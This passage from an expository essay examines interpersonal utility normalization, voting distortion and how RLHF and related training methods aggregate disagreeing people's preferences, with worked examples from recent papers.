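In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) discuss three purposes such a scale might serve. It might describe how people's utilities really compare, limit the influence of someone with extraordinarily strong preferences, or provide a convention that lets people reach an equitable agreement when there is no fact about whose preference is stronger. For the last two purposes, they judge scales by a principle of *equal say*, under which moral theories with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions.

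They argue that range scaling violates the principle. In their example, Sophie has a credence of 1% in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She can save her family from a murderer at her door by lying. Range scaling makes that lie as bad under the ban as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism, so she must not lie, even if her credence in the ban is only one in a hundred million. The ban puts nearly all actions at one end of its scale or the other, so ordinary decisions span its whole scale but only a tiny part of utilitarianism's.

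Their argument for variance is geometric. They treat a person's utilities for *n* options as the coordinates of a point in *n*-dimensional space. Someone who values all options equally has no influence on the choice, and the points for all such people form a straight line. The further someone's point is from that line, the more say they have. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of their utilities, so giving everyone equal say means giving everyone the same variance. But the result depends on how we measure distance. If only the largest coordinate difference counts, the same argument supports range scaling. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors recommend variance only tentatively.

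They also recommend scaling across all the decisions a person might face, rather than separately for each one as in the siblings' table. Separate scaling treats every decision as equally important to everyone. It can also lead to cycles, in which the group prefers one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. But scaling across all decisions requires knowing how people value things that may never come up, which makes it much harder to use.

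Cederborg objects that variance scaling could give one very unusual person complete control of a powerful AI. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, he imagines an AI that rescales billions of people's utilities to the same variance and maximises the sum. The unusual person, Bob, gives the maximum utility to one option and the minimum to all the others. Ordinary people can think of many futures that would be nearly ideal and many that would be nearly the worst possible.

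Suppose there are *N* options, and Bob's utility is 1 for one of them and 0 for the rest. Its standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so dividing by it puts his favourite about $\sqrt{N}$ units above everything else. Someone who gives 1 to half the options and 0 to the other half has a standard deviation of 0.5, so their best and worst options end up only two units apart. Bob can therefore outvote about $\sqrt{N}/2$ such people. With a million options that is 500 people, and with 10²¹ options it is about 16 billion, more than the world's population. An AI that can arrange the world in many slightly different ways could easily have 10²¹ options.

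A person choosing between moral theories compares only a few actions, so no theory gets an advantage like Bob's. Range scaling wouldn't give Bob an advantage either, since his best and worst options are as far apart as anyone's. Armstrong's scale also wouldn't favour him, but it does favour people who are nearly content with everyone else's favourites. If people value their own favourite at 1, someone who values the others' favourites at 0.9 has a gap a tenth as large as someone who values them at 0, so her utilities count ten times as much. She may then be able to block a compromise that others want and she dislikes. Each formula gives some preferences more weight because of how their utilities are spread across the options, and a group that adopts one should find out which of its members benefit.

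### Rough comparisons

Pivato thinks that people can often make crude comparisons of well-being without a formula. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his are in a concentration camp, almost everyone would readily say that Zara is better off. People make similar judgments about themselves when they say they were happier at university than at school, or choose an education that will change what they care about. Policies that change people's preferences can also require such judgments. If a depressed patient no longer wants to die after treatment, we would misjudge the treatment by consulting only her earlier preferences.

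*Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) shows how a rough comparison of two people's utilities can be enough to choose between options. Suppose a mediator knows only that a unit of stakeholder 2's utility counts for between half and twice as much as a unit of stakeholder 1's. With C at (0.8, 0.4), moving from the fair draw to C gives stakeholder 1 a gain of 0.3 and stakeholder 2 a loss of 0.1. That loss counts for at most 0.2 units of stakeholder 1's utility, so C is better at every exchange rate in the range. If C were worth only 0.3 to stakeholder 2, the loss could count for anything from 0.1 to 0.4, and the mediator could not rank C against the fair draw.

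In large groups, errors in the exchange rates may cancel out. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, assumes that each voter's utilities have a true conversion factor that nobody knows. These factors are independent of one another and have an average of 1. Voters also make independent errors when they report their utilities. The planner ignores the conversion factors and picks the option with the highest average report. Pivato proves that this option's average welfare falls short of the best possible by more than δ with a probability below *p*, provided that the number of voters is at least

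$$8 \; \frac{M^2\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{p\,\delta^2}$$

where *M* limits the size of the utilities, $\sigma_c^2$ limits the variance of the conversion factors and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ limits the variance of the errors. In his example, with utilities between −9 and 9, 600,000 voters are enough for a 99% chance of coming within 0.2 of the best average, or about 1.1% of the utility range.

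Averaging can help in a country, but not between two siblings. It also fails if the people on one side of a dispute care more than the people on the other. Suppose 600,000 people want A and 400,000 want B, with reports scaled from 0 to 1, but each supporter of B stands to gain twice as much as each supporter of A. A wins on the reports by 600,000 to 400,000, but B wins on the true totals by 800,000 to 600,000. Adding more voters in the same proportions doesn't correct the error. Minorities often ask for special treatment because an issue matters more to them, so averaging cannot replace a comparison in the cases where they most need one.

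### What rankings alone can achieve

If people report only rankings, a planner who wants the highest total welfare has to guess the utilities behind them. The *distortion* of a rule is the worst-case ratio between the highest achievable total welfare and the total the rule achieves. A distortion of 2 means the rule always achieves at least half the total that a planner who knew the utilities could.

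Much of the research treats people and options as points in space, and a person's cost as their distance from the chosen option. With costs instead of utilities, the ratio is the rule's total cost divided by the lowest possible total. Suppose options X and Y are two miles apart, and half the people rank each first. If a deterministic rule picks X, Y's supporters may all live at Y, while X's supporters live almost halfway to Y. X is then two miles from Y's supporters and about one mile from its own, an average of about 1.5 miles. The average for Y is about 0.5 miles, so picking X has about three times the minimum cost. No deterministic rule can avoid this risk, because the reverse arrangement, in which Y is the worse choice, produces the same rankings. A fair draw between X and Y has an average cost of one mile, about twice the minimum.

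*Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) cites a proof by Elliot Anshelevich and John Postl that random dictatorship has a distortion of 3 − 2/*n* for *n* voters. This ratio can be large even when the loss is trivial. For example, X and Y are two miles apart, 99 of 100 people live at X, and the other lives halfway between them and votes for Y. The total distance travelled is 1 mile if X is chosen and 199 miles if Y is chosen. Random dictatorship picks Y with probability 0.01, so the expected total is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 199 = 2.98 miles. That is nearly three times the minimum, but the average person travels only about 0.03 miles instead of 0.01.

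Random dictatorship thus does slightly better than the best deterministic rules. *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020) presents a deterministic rule with a distortion of 3, the lowest possible for such a rule. More elaborate lotteries improve on both. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) credits Charikar, Ramakrishnan, Wang and Wu with the first improvement, a rule with a distortion of at most 2.753. It combines two lotteries, one of which draws a voter and selects that voter's favourite from a restricted set of options. No rule can guarantee a distortion below about 2.1126 for every number of options. In February 2026, *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) described the gap between 2.753 and the theoretical minimum as a central open problem. In August, *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (2026) nearly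 closed that gap.

These better lotteries are not strategy-proof. If everyone ranks X first, they might all be located at X, so any chance of another option would make the distortion infinite. A rule with finite distortion must then choose X with certainty. By Gibbard's theorem, random dictatorship is the only strategy-proof rule that does this when there are three or more options. So reducing the worst case from about 3 to 2.14 lets some voters gain by lying, and the 2.14 bound was derived assuming that everyone votes honestly.

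Distances also include a comparison between people, because a mile costs everyone the same. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, make a similar assumption by putting everyone's utilities on a common scale from 0 to 1, but they allow for mistakes in the rankings. If one option is worth *d* more than another to a voter, the voter ranks it higher with probability

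$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}}$$

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. At β = 5, voters rank two options correctly 99% of the time if the difference is 1, and 62% of the time if it is 0.1. The table compares random dictatorship with two deterministic rules. *Copeland* selects the option that wins the most head-to-head votes, and *Borda* gives points for places in each ranking.

| Rule | Distortion with distances | Distortion with noisy rankings at β = 5 |
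|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 3 − 2/*n* | Grows in proportion to the number of options |
| Copeland | 5 | At most 5.07 |
| Borda | Grows with the number of voters or options | At most 5.07 |

The draw does badly with noisy rankings because it copies one person's mistakes, while the other rules average over everyone's. Suppose there are 100 options, and everyone values one of them at 0.01 and the others at 0. At β = 5, each voter ranks the good option first only about 1% of the time, so the draw almost always misses it. In a large enough group, the good option gets slightly more points than the others, so Borda picks it. Again the ratio is enormous and the loss is at most 0.01 per person. But these voters all want the same thing, so this weakness of the draw has nothing to do with conflict.

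*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applied this framework to the training of language models, which developers often adjust using people's choices between pairs of answers. Alipour and Goyal report two of the paper's main bounds. When β is large, Borda's distortion is at least about β. *Maximal lotteries*, a randomised rule based on head-to-head votes, have a distortion of about β/2 (2.53 at β = 5), which is the best possible among randomised rules that meet a condition about options that lose to all others. Some training methods combine comparisons much as Borda does, so in the worst case they could produce about half the welfare that a maximal lottery guarantees from the same data.

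Even these guarantees depend on comparable utilities. The model uses the same β for everyone, so if two people choose equally consistently between the same two answers, it treats them as caring equally about the difference. It would not distinguish someone who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly from someone who cares very little but chooses carefully. Pivato makes this objection to election models that use one formula to turn every voter's utilities into voting probabilities, because the formula assumes a comparison between people that no one has defended.

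### Asking how much an answer matters

Developers could ask people how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method based only on which answer people prefer can always find the best available model. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error in its answer to one question, and a second model slightly improves its answers to two others. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far better if the medical correction is worth 100 and each small improvement is worth 0.2.

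Repeating the comparisons doesn't necessarily show how strong a preference is. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. The usual statistical model, which infers the strength of a preference from how often people choose each answer, would treat the two improvements as equally important.

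Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. The participants said this took them roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on the choices, and training on the amounts also improved scores on later tests. The participants didn't pay the amounts they stated, so the study doesn't show how people would answer if they had to pay or if exaggerating could get them the model they wanted.

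Whitfill and Slocum say that the experiment concerns what a single developer wants, not how to combine the values of people who disagree. A developer can treat the five participants' answers as imperfect measurements of the same thing. If the participants were stakeholders, their amounts would depend on their wealth as well as their values. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation to put the answers on a common scale. This is a form of variance scaling, so someone who, much like Bob, offers a large sum for one improvement and almost nothing for most others would have a lot of influence over that one.

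## What studies of AI training show

Developers who train language models on people's judgments usually collect choices between answers rather than amounts of money. When those people disagree, the training method may work more like a blended objective or more like a random draw. The research consists of theorems, simulations using existing records of people's choices, and small training experiments. None of the studies tested a random draw or a negotiated lottery in a system that the public uses.

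### How training turns comparisons into scores

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid labellers see a prompt with two possible answers and pick the better one. The developers then fit a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score *r*, so that the scores predict the labellers' choices:

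$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

Finally, they adjust the language model to favour high-scoring answers without straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

The formula treats the labellers as noisy observers of a single score. If 60% of labels favour the first answer, the fitted gap between the scores is the same whether every labeller was unsure or 60% firmly preferred the first answer and 40% the second. In the second case, one set of scores represents people who disagree, so fitting it amounts to choosing a rule for combining their values.

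With unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, that rule is the Borda count, which ranks answers by how often a random labeller prefers them to a random alternative. Suppose three equal factions have different favourites but all rank a fourth answer second. The fourth answer beats each favourite by two to one, so it gets the highest score, whereas choosing a faction at random and using its favourite would never select it. But the Borda count would select the fourth answer even if everyone valued it only a tenth as much as their favourite and would prefer a one-in-three chance of getting that favourite.

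The result also depends on how hard the developers push the model towards high scores. If the original model gave two answers equally often, the trained model's choices follow the same formula with the gap between the scores multiplied by κ, the strength of the push. When 60% of labellers prefer the first answer, the trained model gives it 60% of the time at κ = 1, which preserves the minority's share, and 98% of the time at κ = 10, which nearly eliminates it. Many developers also keep only the majority's choice for each pair before they fit the scores, which discards the minority's votes. Moore, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reported early evidence that standard training may make the distribution of a model's answers match the distribution of views in a population less closely.

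### A model's effect on each person

In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues published a way to calculate what a trained model does for each person whose values it is meant to serve. They assume that every query is a choice between two options, each described by a list of numerical features. The list α gives the first option's features minus the second's, and $\theta_n$ lists how much person *n* values one unit of each feature. Under their linear-utility assumption, the first option is worth $\theta_n \cdot \alpha$ more to her than the second, where the dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding the results.

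If the model picks the first option with probability *p*, her average gain over a model that picks at random is

$$U_n = E\big[(p - \tfrac12)\,\theta_n\cdot\alpha\big] = \theta_n \cdot \psi, \qquad \psi = E\big[(p-\tfrac12)\,\alpha\big]$$

where *E* is the average over queries. Wojtowicz and colleagues call ψ the model's *impact*. It lists how much more of each feature the model delivers than random choice would. Everyone faces the same impact but values it differently, as shoppers might value the same basket of goods.

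Suppose a program assigns food donations and faces two kinds of choice equally often. In one, the first recipient is one unit nearer to the donor than the second. In the other, the first is one unit poorer. Nina values nearness at 2 and poverty at 1. Omar values poverty at 3 and nearness at −1, because he thinks remote areas get too little. The table shows how much each of them gains over random choice.

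| Model | Picks the nearer recipient | Picks the poorer recipient | Impact | Nina gains | Omar gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina's ideal | Always | Always | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Omar's ideal | Never | Always | (−0.25, 0.25) | −0.25 | 1 |
| Fair draw between the two | Half the time, on average | Always | (0, 0.25), on average | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| One model that mixes | Half the time | Always | (0, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.75 |

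The last two rows have the same gains because each person's gain depends only on the impact, and the average impact of the two ideal models is (0, 0.25).

### One fixed model in place of a draw

A real model faces a huge number of different queries and has far fewer adjustable parameters, so its developers can't set the probability for each query separately. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' framework, a single list of parameters θ determines them all:

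$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot\alpha}}$$

They prove that a single list of parameters, θ, can still match the expected welfare of any random dictatorship, either exactly or as closely as the developers like. The impacts that models can achieve form a convex set, so the set contains every weighted average of people's ideal impacts. The impact is also the slope of a bowl-shaped function of θ. This slope changes steadily and never repeats a value, so each impact in the interior of the set corresponds to one θ, apart from differences that affect none of the queries. The developers can therefore average the ideal impacts and solve for θ.

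A finite θ can approach an average on the edge of the set but never reach it. For example, Nina and Omar both want the poorer recipient chosen every time. No finite θ gives that choice a probability of exactly 100%, but a large enough θ gives it 99.99%.

To calculate a person's ideal impact, the developers need to know only which option she would pick for each query, not how strongly she prefers it. She therefore gains nothing by exaggerating, and the fixed model is as strategy-proof as the random draw it replaces. Like separate draws, it also avoids the risk that one winner controls every decision.

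Linear utility permits other strategy-proof rules. The developers could settle each query by a majority vote based on people's reported values. A person's welfare is a sum over queries, and her vote on a query can only move its outcome towards the option she names, so she has no reason to lie. The theorems that single out random dictatorship allow a wider range of preferences than linear utility does. However, majority voting lacks the protection that a random draw gives minorities.

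### Pooled training as a random choice of labeller

Standard training pools all the labels and ignores who gave them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the fitted model has the same impact as picking one of a query's labellers at random and giving the answer that person would choose.

The proof takes one step. Let μ be the share of labels that favour the first option. At the best fit, a small change in θ no longer reduces the prediction error, which requires

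$$E\big[(\mu - p)\,\alpha\big] = 0 \quad\text{and therefore}\quad E\big[(p-\tfrac12)\,\alpha\big] = E\big[(\mu-\tfrac12)\,\alpha\big]$$

The left side of the second equation is the fitted model's impact, and the right side is the impact of answering as a random labeller would. The model does not have to match the labels on any single query, because only the averages must agree.

If every labeller always chooses the option they value more, and each labeller's share of the labels is the same for every query, pooled training is a random dictatorship in which each person's chance of being chosen equals their share of the labels. A developer that gets 90% of its labels from one country has in effect set a 90% chance that the person chosen is from that country, perhaps without meaning to.

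The theorem assumes that the training queries resemble those the model will face later, and that the model answers with the fitted probabilities, which corresponds to κ = 1. If training pushes the model harder toward high-scoring answers, the same scores produce results much closer to majority rule. Whether a commercial model behaves like a random draw therefore depends on both how its developers fit the scores and how they use them.

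Pooled training also stops being equivalent to random dictatorship when labellers don't always choose the answer they prefer. An honest labeller who slightly prefers one answer might choose it 60% of the time. By choosing it every time, she moves the model further in her direction. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such exaggeration always benefits the labeller in their model when labels depend on the strength of people's preferences. Pooled training becomes strategy-proof only in the limit where people choose with perfect consistency.

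### How badly the draw can do

Suppose a model always faces the same query, and ten people care about the answer. One gains 20 from the first option, and each of the other nine gains 1 from the second, so the options total 20 and 9. Choosing between the options at random averages 14.5, and the maximiser, which always picks the option with the higher total, scores 5.5 more. An equal draw, which picks one person at random and follows their preference, chooses the first option only 10% of the time. It averages 10.1, which is 4.4 less than choosing between the options at random, because it usually follows the majority, whose preferences are weak.

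Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a general version. Whatever probabilities the draw uses, there are preferences for which it achieves less than a thousandth of the maximum gain, or less than any other positive fraction. (They assume that the welfare weights are not all on one person and that impacts can vary in at least two dimensions.)

The proof uses people who want almost exactly opposite things. Suppose there are two people and two equally common queries, each with two options. To person 1, the first option is worth 21 more than the second on the first query and 9 more on the second query. To person 2, it is worth 19 less and 11 less. Their ideal models always make opposite choices, so a fair draw between those models gains neither person anything over choosing options at random. A maximiser picks the first option on the first query and the second option on the second, for a total gain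 across both people of 1 per query.

But the maximiser's total consists of a gain of 3 for person 1 and a loss of 2 for person 2, and each would have gained 7.5 from their own ideal model. The draw's share of the maximum is zero here, but the maximum is small, so the draw misses only a small total gain. The share also depends on the starting point: in the ten-person case, the draw gets about half of the maximiser's total if we count from zero instead of from random choice.

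### Simulations on four sets of human choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues used people's choices from four earlier studies to see how large the loss might be in practice. They estimated each person's $\theta_n$, treated the recorded queries as the ones a model would face, and calculated the welfare that different rules would produce. These are simulations on human data, so nobody experienced the resulting decisions.

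The largest dataset the study describes in detail is Community Alignment, in which people in five countries compared language models' answers. The analysis covers 2,387 annotators and reduces the answers to 15 features. The smallest dataset comes from 412 Food Rescue, a food donation programme, where 19 people each made 45 choices. The table gives the loss from an equal draw as a percentage of the maximum welfare. I converted the study's measure of agreement into the average size of the majority on a query.

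| Data | What people chose between | Average majority | Loss from the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients | 83% | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | Two answers from a language model | 80% | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | Two recipients of donated food | 76% | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | Two groups in the path of a self-driving car | 71% | 41.8% |

The loss rises as agreement falls. If everyone cared equally about every query and all majorities were the same size, a majority of 83% would mean a loss of 34%, since the draw would follow the majority 83% of the time and go against it 17% of the time. The actual loss for kidneys is less than half that, possibly because people agree most on the queries where most is at stake.

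Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute the limited losses to the data lacking the extreme conflicts in their proof. That seems right, but a loss of 42% is not small. The Moral Machine figure is also the least reliable. When they used part of each person's choices to predict the rest in a sample of 200 people, their predictions were right only 60% of the time, barely better than guessing. Errors in the estimated preferences can look like disagreement between people, so the true loss may be lower. All four percentages also depend on treating people who choose more consistently as caring more, as do the distortion results for noisy rankings.

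In the Community Alignment data, some annotators would have been worse off than if responses had been chosen at random, whether the developers maximised total welfare, pooled the labels or drew at random among the annotators' values. Average welfare was lower under the draw, but when the simulation treated people's choices as highly consistent, welfare varied least between people under the draw in all four data sets.

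Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested maximising total welfare with a *harm floor*, a level below which nobody may fall. The calculation gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. With a floor of zero, nobody does worse than under random choice. The floors removed the worst results for Community Alignment annotators, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. Protecting a few people caused almost all of this loss. Removing any one of them would have let the model move back towards maximum total welfare, which would have benefited nearly everyone else.

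The developers could instead set each person's floor at what they would expect from the draw. Nobody would then reject the blended objective in favour of the draw, much as in a bargain where the draw is the fallback. This doesn't always improve on the draw. For Nina and Omar, the only impact that meets both floors is the same as the draw's.

### What linear utility leaves out

These simulations can't show whether people prefer a compromise to a draw, because they assume linear utility. Under that assumption, a model that sides with Nina half the time is worth as much to her as a coin flip between one that always sides with her and one that never does. The two sides of Jensen's inequality are therefore equal whatever the data. The table shows losses because it compares the draw with the maximised sum, which no draw can beat.

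Wojtowicz and colleagues tested one kind of curvature by adding the square of each feature to people's utilities, so that, for example, a patient's tenth year on the waiting list could matter more or less than the first. This clearly improved predictions only for kidney allocation, where accuracy rose from 87.8% to 89.1%. Across the four data sets, ignoring the squared terms when choosing a model reduced welfare by at most 4%.

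But this curvature applies within each choice, and the analysis still adds up the results across queries. It therefore cannot represent someone who tolerates losing a third of the decisions but considers losing half a disaster. To learn how common such people are, researchers would have to offer people a choice between a model that follows their values half the time and a 50% chance of getting one that always does.

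### Queries with more than two answers

Pooled training can match a random labeller in this framework because every query has two options. With three or more, pooled comparisons don't reveal what share of people rank each option first, which is the probability that a random dictatorship would choose it.

A method that uses only pairwise comparisons can't distinguish between some groups for which a random dictatorship would choose differently. Suppose half of one group ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second group, half ranks them B, A, C and half ranks them C, A, B. Every comparison splits 50–50 in both groups. But B is nobody's favourite in the first group and half the people's favourite in the second, so a random dictatorship would never choose B in the first group and would choose it half the time in the second.

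Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, prove that this rules out an exact random dictatorship, although it satisfies all four of the conditions they want a training method to meet:

- Moving an answer up in someone's ranking never makes it less likely.
- The method favours an answer that everyone prefers.
- Each answer's probability is at least some guaranteed fraction of the share of people who rank it first.
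- A group that lies can raise its favourite's probability only to a limit that depends on the group's size.

Borda's rule and maximal lotteries fail the last two conditions, since a majority of 50.1% can take everything.

Kim and colleagues' substitute starts from each answer's worst result in any head-to-head comparison. If only 30% of people prefer an answer to its strongest rival, at most 30% can rank it first. The method uses these upper limits in place of the real shares, scaled to add up to 100%. In both of the groups above, every answer has a limit of 50%, so each gets a probability of one third. An answer that half the people rank first therefore gets two thirds of its proper share. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on comparisons alone can do well in every case. With 20 answers, no such method can guarantee each group more than a tenth of its share.

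The proportional method was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard RLHF chose films that beat a random alternative 78% of the time, but left at least one film's supporters with nothing. The proportional method's choices beat a random alternative 60% of the time, and it gave each film's supporters at least 49% of their share. The method was then used to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to name a favourite colour on behalf of 1,000 simulated people. The worst-served group got only 9% of its share, though a standard training method gave it practically nothing. A further test used judgments from another language model. Neither language-model experiment used real people's judgments, so they provide little evidence of how real people would fare.

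Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with several weighted ones. They call the set *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that score the first answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. Developers could train a separate language model on each reward model and pick one at random for each request, with probability equal to its weight. The choice would be among points of view inferred in training, not among actual stakeholders. Developers could also show users several answers or let them choose a model.

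Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of reward models can be approximately calibrated however many people it represents. If 70% of people prefer an answer, a single model that always takes one side has to predict either 100% or 0%, but two models that disagree, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, can match the vote exactly. In tests on four data sets, three of them with human judgments, sets of two to four reward models matched the votes better than any such single model could. To check that the reward models differed, the researchers used each one to rank sampled answers instead of training a new language model on it.

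Calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee that answers are chosen in proportion to how many people rank them first. Two equally weighted reward models, one ranking the answers A, B, C and the other C, B, A, are perfectly calibrated to the second group above. But picking one of the models at random and using its top answer would never select B, which half of that group ranks first.

Halpern and colleagues also propose a way to remove extreme points of view. They measure how often each reward model disagrees with a random person, and prove that dropping the models that disagree most often does limited damage to calibration. The disagreement rate measures unpopularity, not harm, so this method could exclude a harmless minority that disagrees with most people about nearly everything, while keeping a reward model that is conventional except that it gives one atrocity a high score.

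### Lotteries that everyone accepts

Stakeholders may care less about proportional influence than about whether the result meets their minimum standard. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) presents a method for finding a lottery that every stakeholder will accept. It proposes lotteries and asks individual stakeholders only whether a proposal is acceptable. Like bargaining, the method requires no comparison between people.

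The table gives their example, with two columns added for comparison. The equal draw gives each stakeholder's favourite a one-third chance, and the tailored lottery gives the three options chances of 25%, 60% and 15%.

| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Equal draw | Tailored lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.725 |
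| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

No single option is acceptable to all three stakeholders. An equally weighted blend selects option 2, which has the highest total, but stakeholder 3 rejects it. Stakeholder 2 rejects the equal draw. The tailored lottery satisfies all three by giving option 2 more weight than the equal draw does, which reduces stakeholder 3's surplus.

Choo and colleagues prove that their method always finds an acceptable lottery if one exists, and otherwise shows that none does, provided that utilities and minimums come in steps of a known size. For example, two stakeholders who each insist on a 60% chance of their own favourite, and get nothing from the other's, can't both be satisfied. The people in charge then know that they need new options rather than more negotiation. Any method that is always right must ask more questions as the number of stakeholders grows,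 but a randomised version often needs to learn the exact limits of only a small fraction of stakeholders.

These theorems apply to stakeholders who answer honestly and judge a lottery by its expected utility. Either assumption can fail when a company wants approval for an AI system. A stakeholder who would accept 0.6 can hold out for 0.7 by rejecting earlier proposals. And if a safety team's requirement is absolute, sending 10% of the traffic to a safer model won't make the other 90% acceptable.
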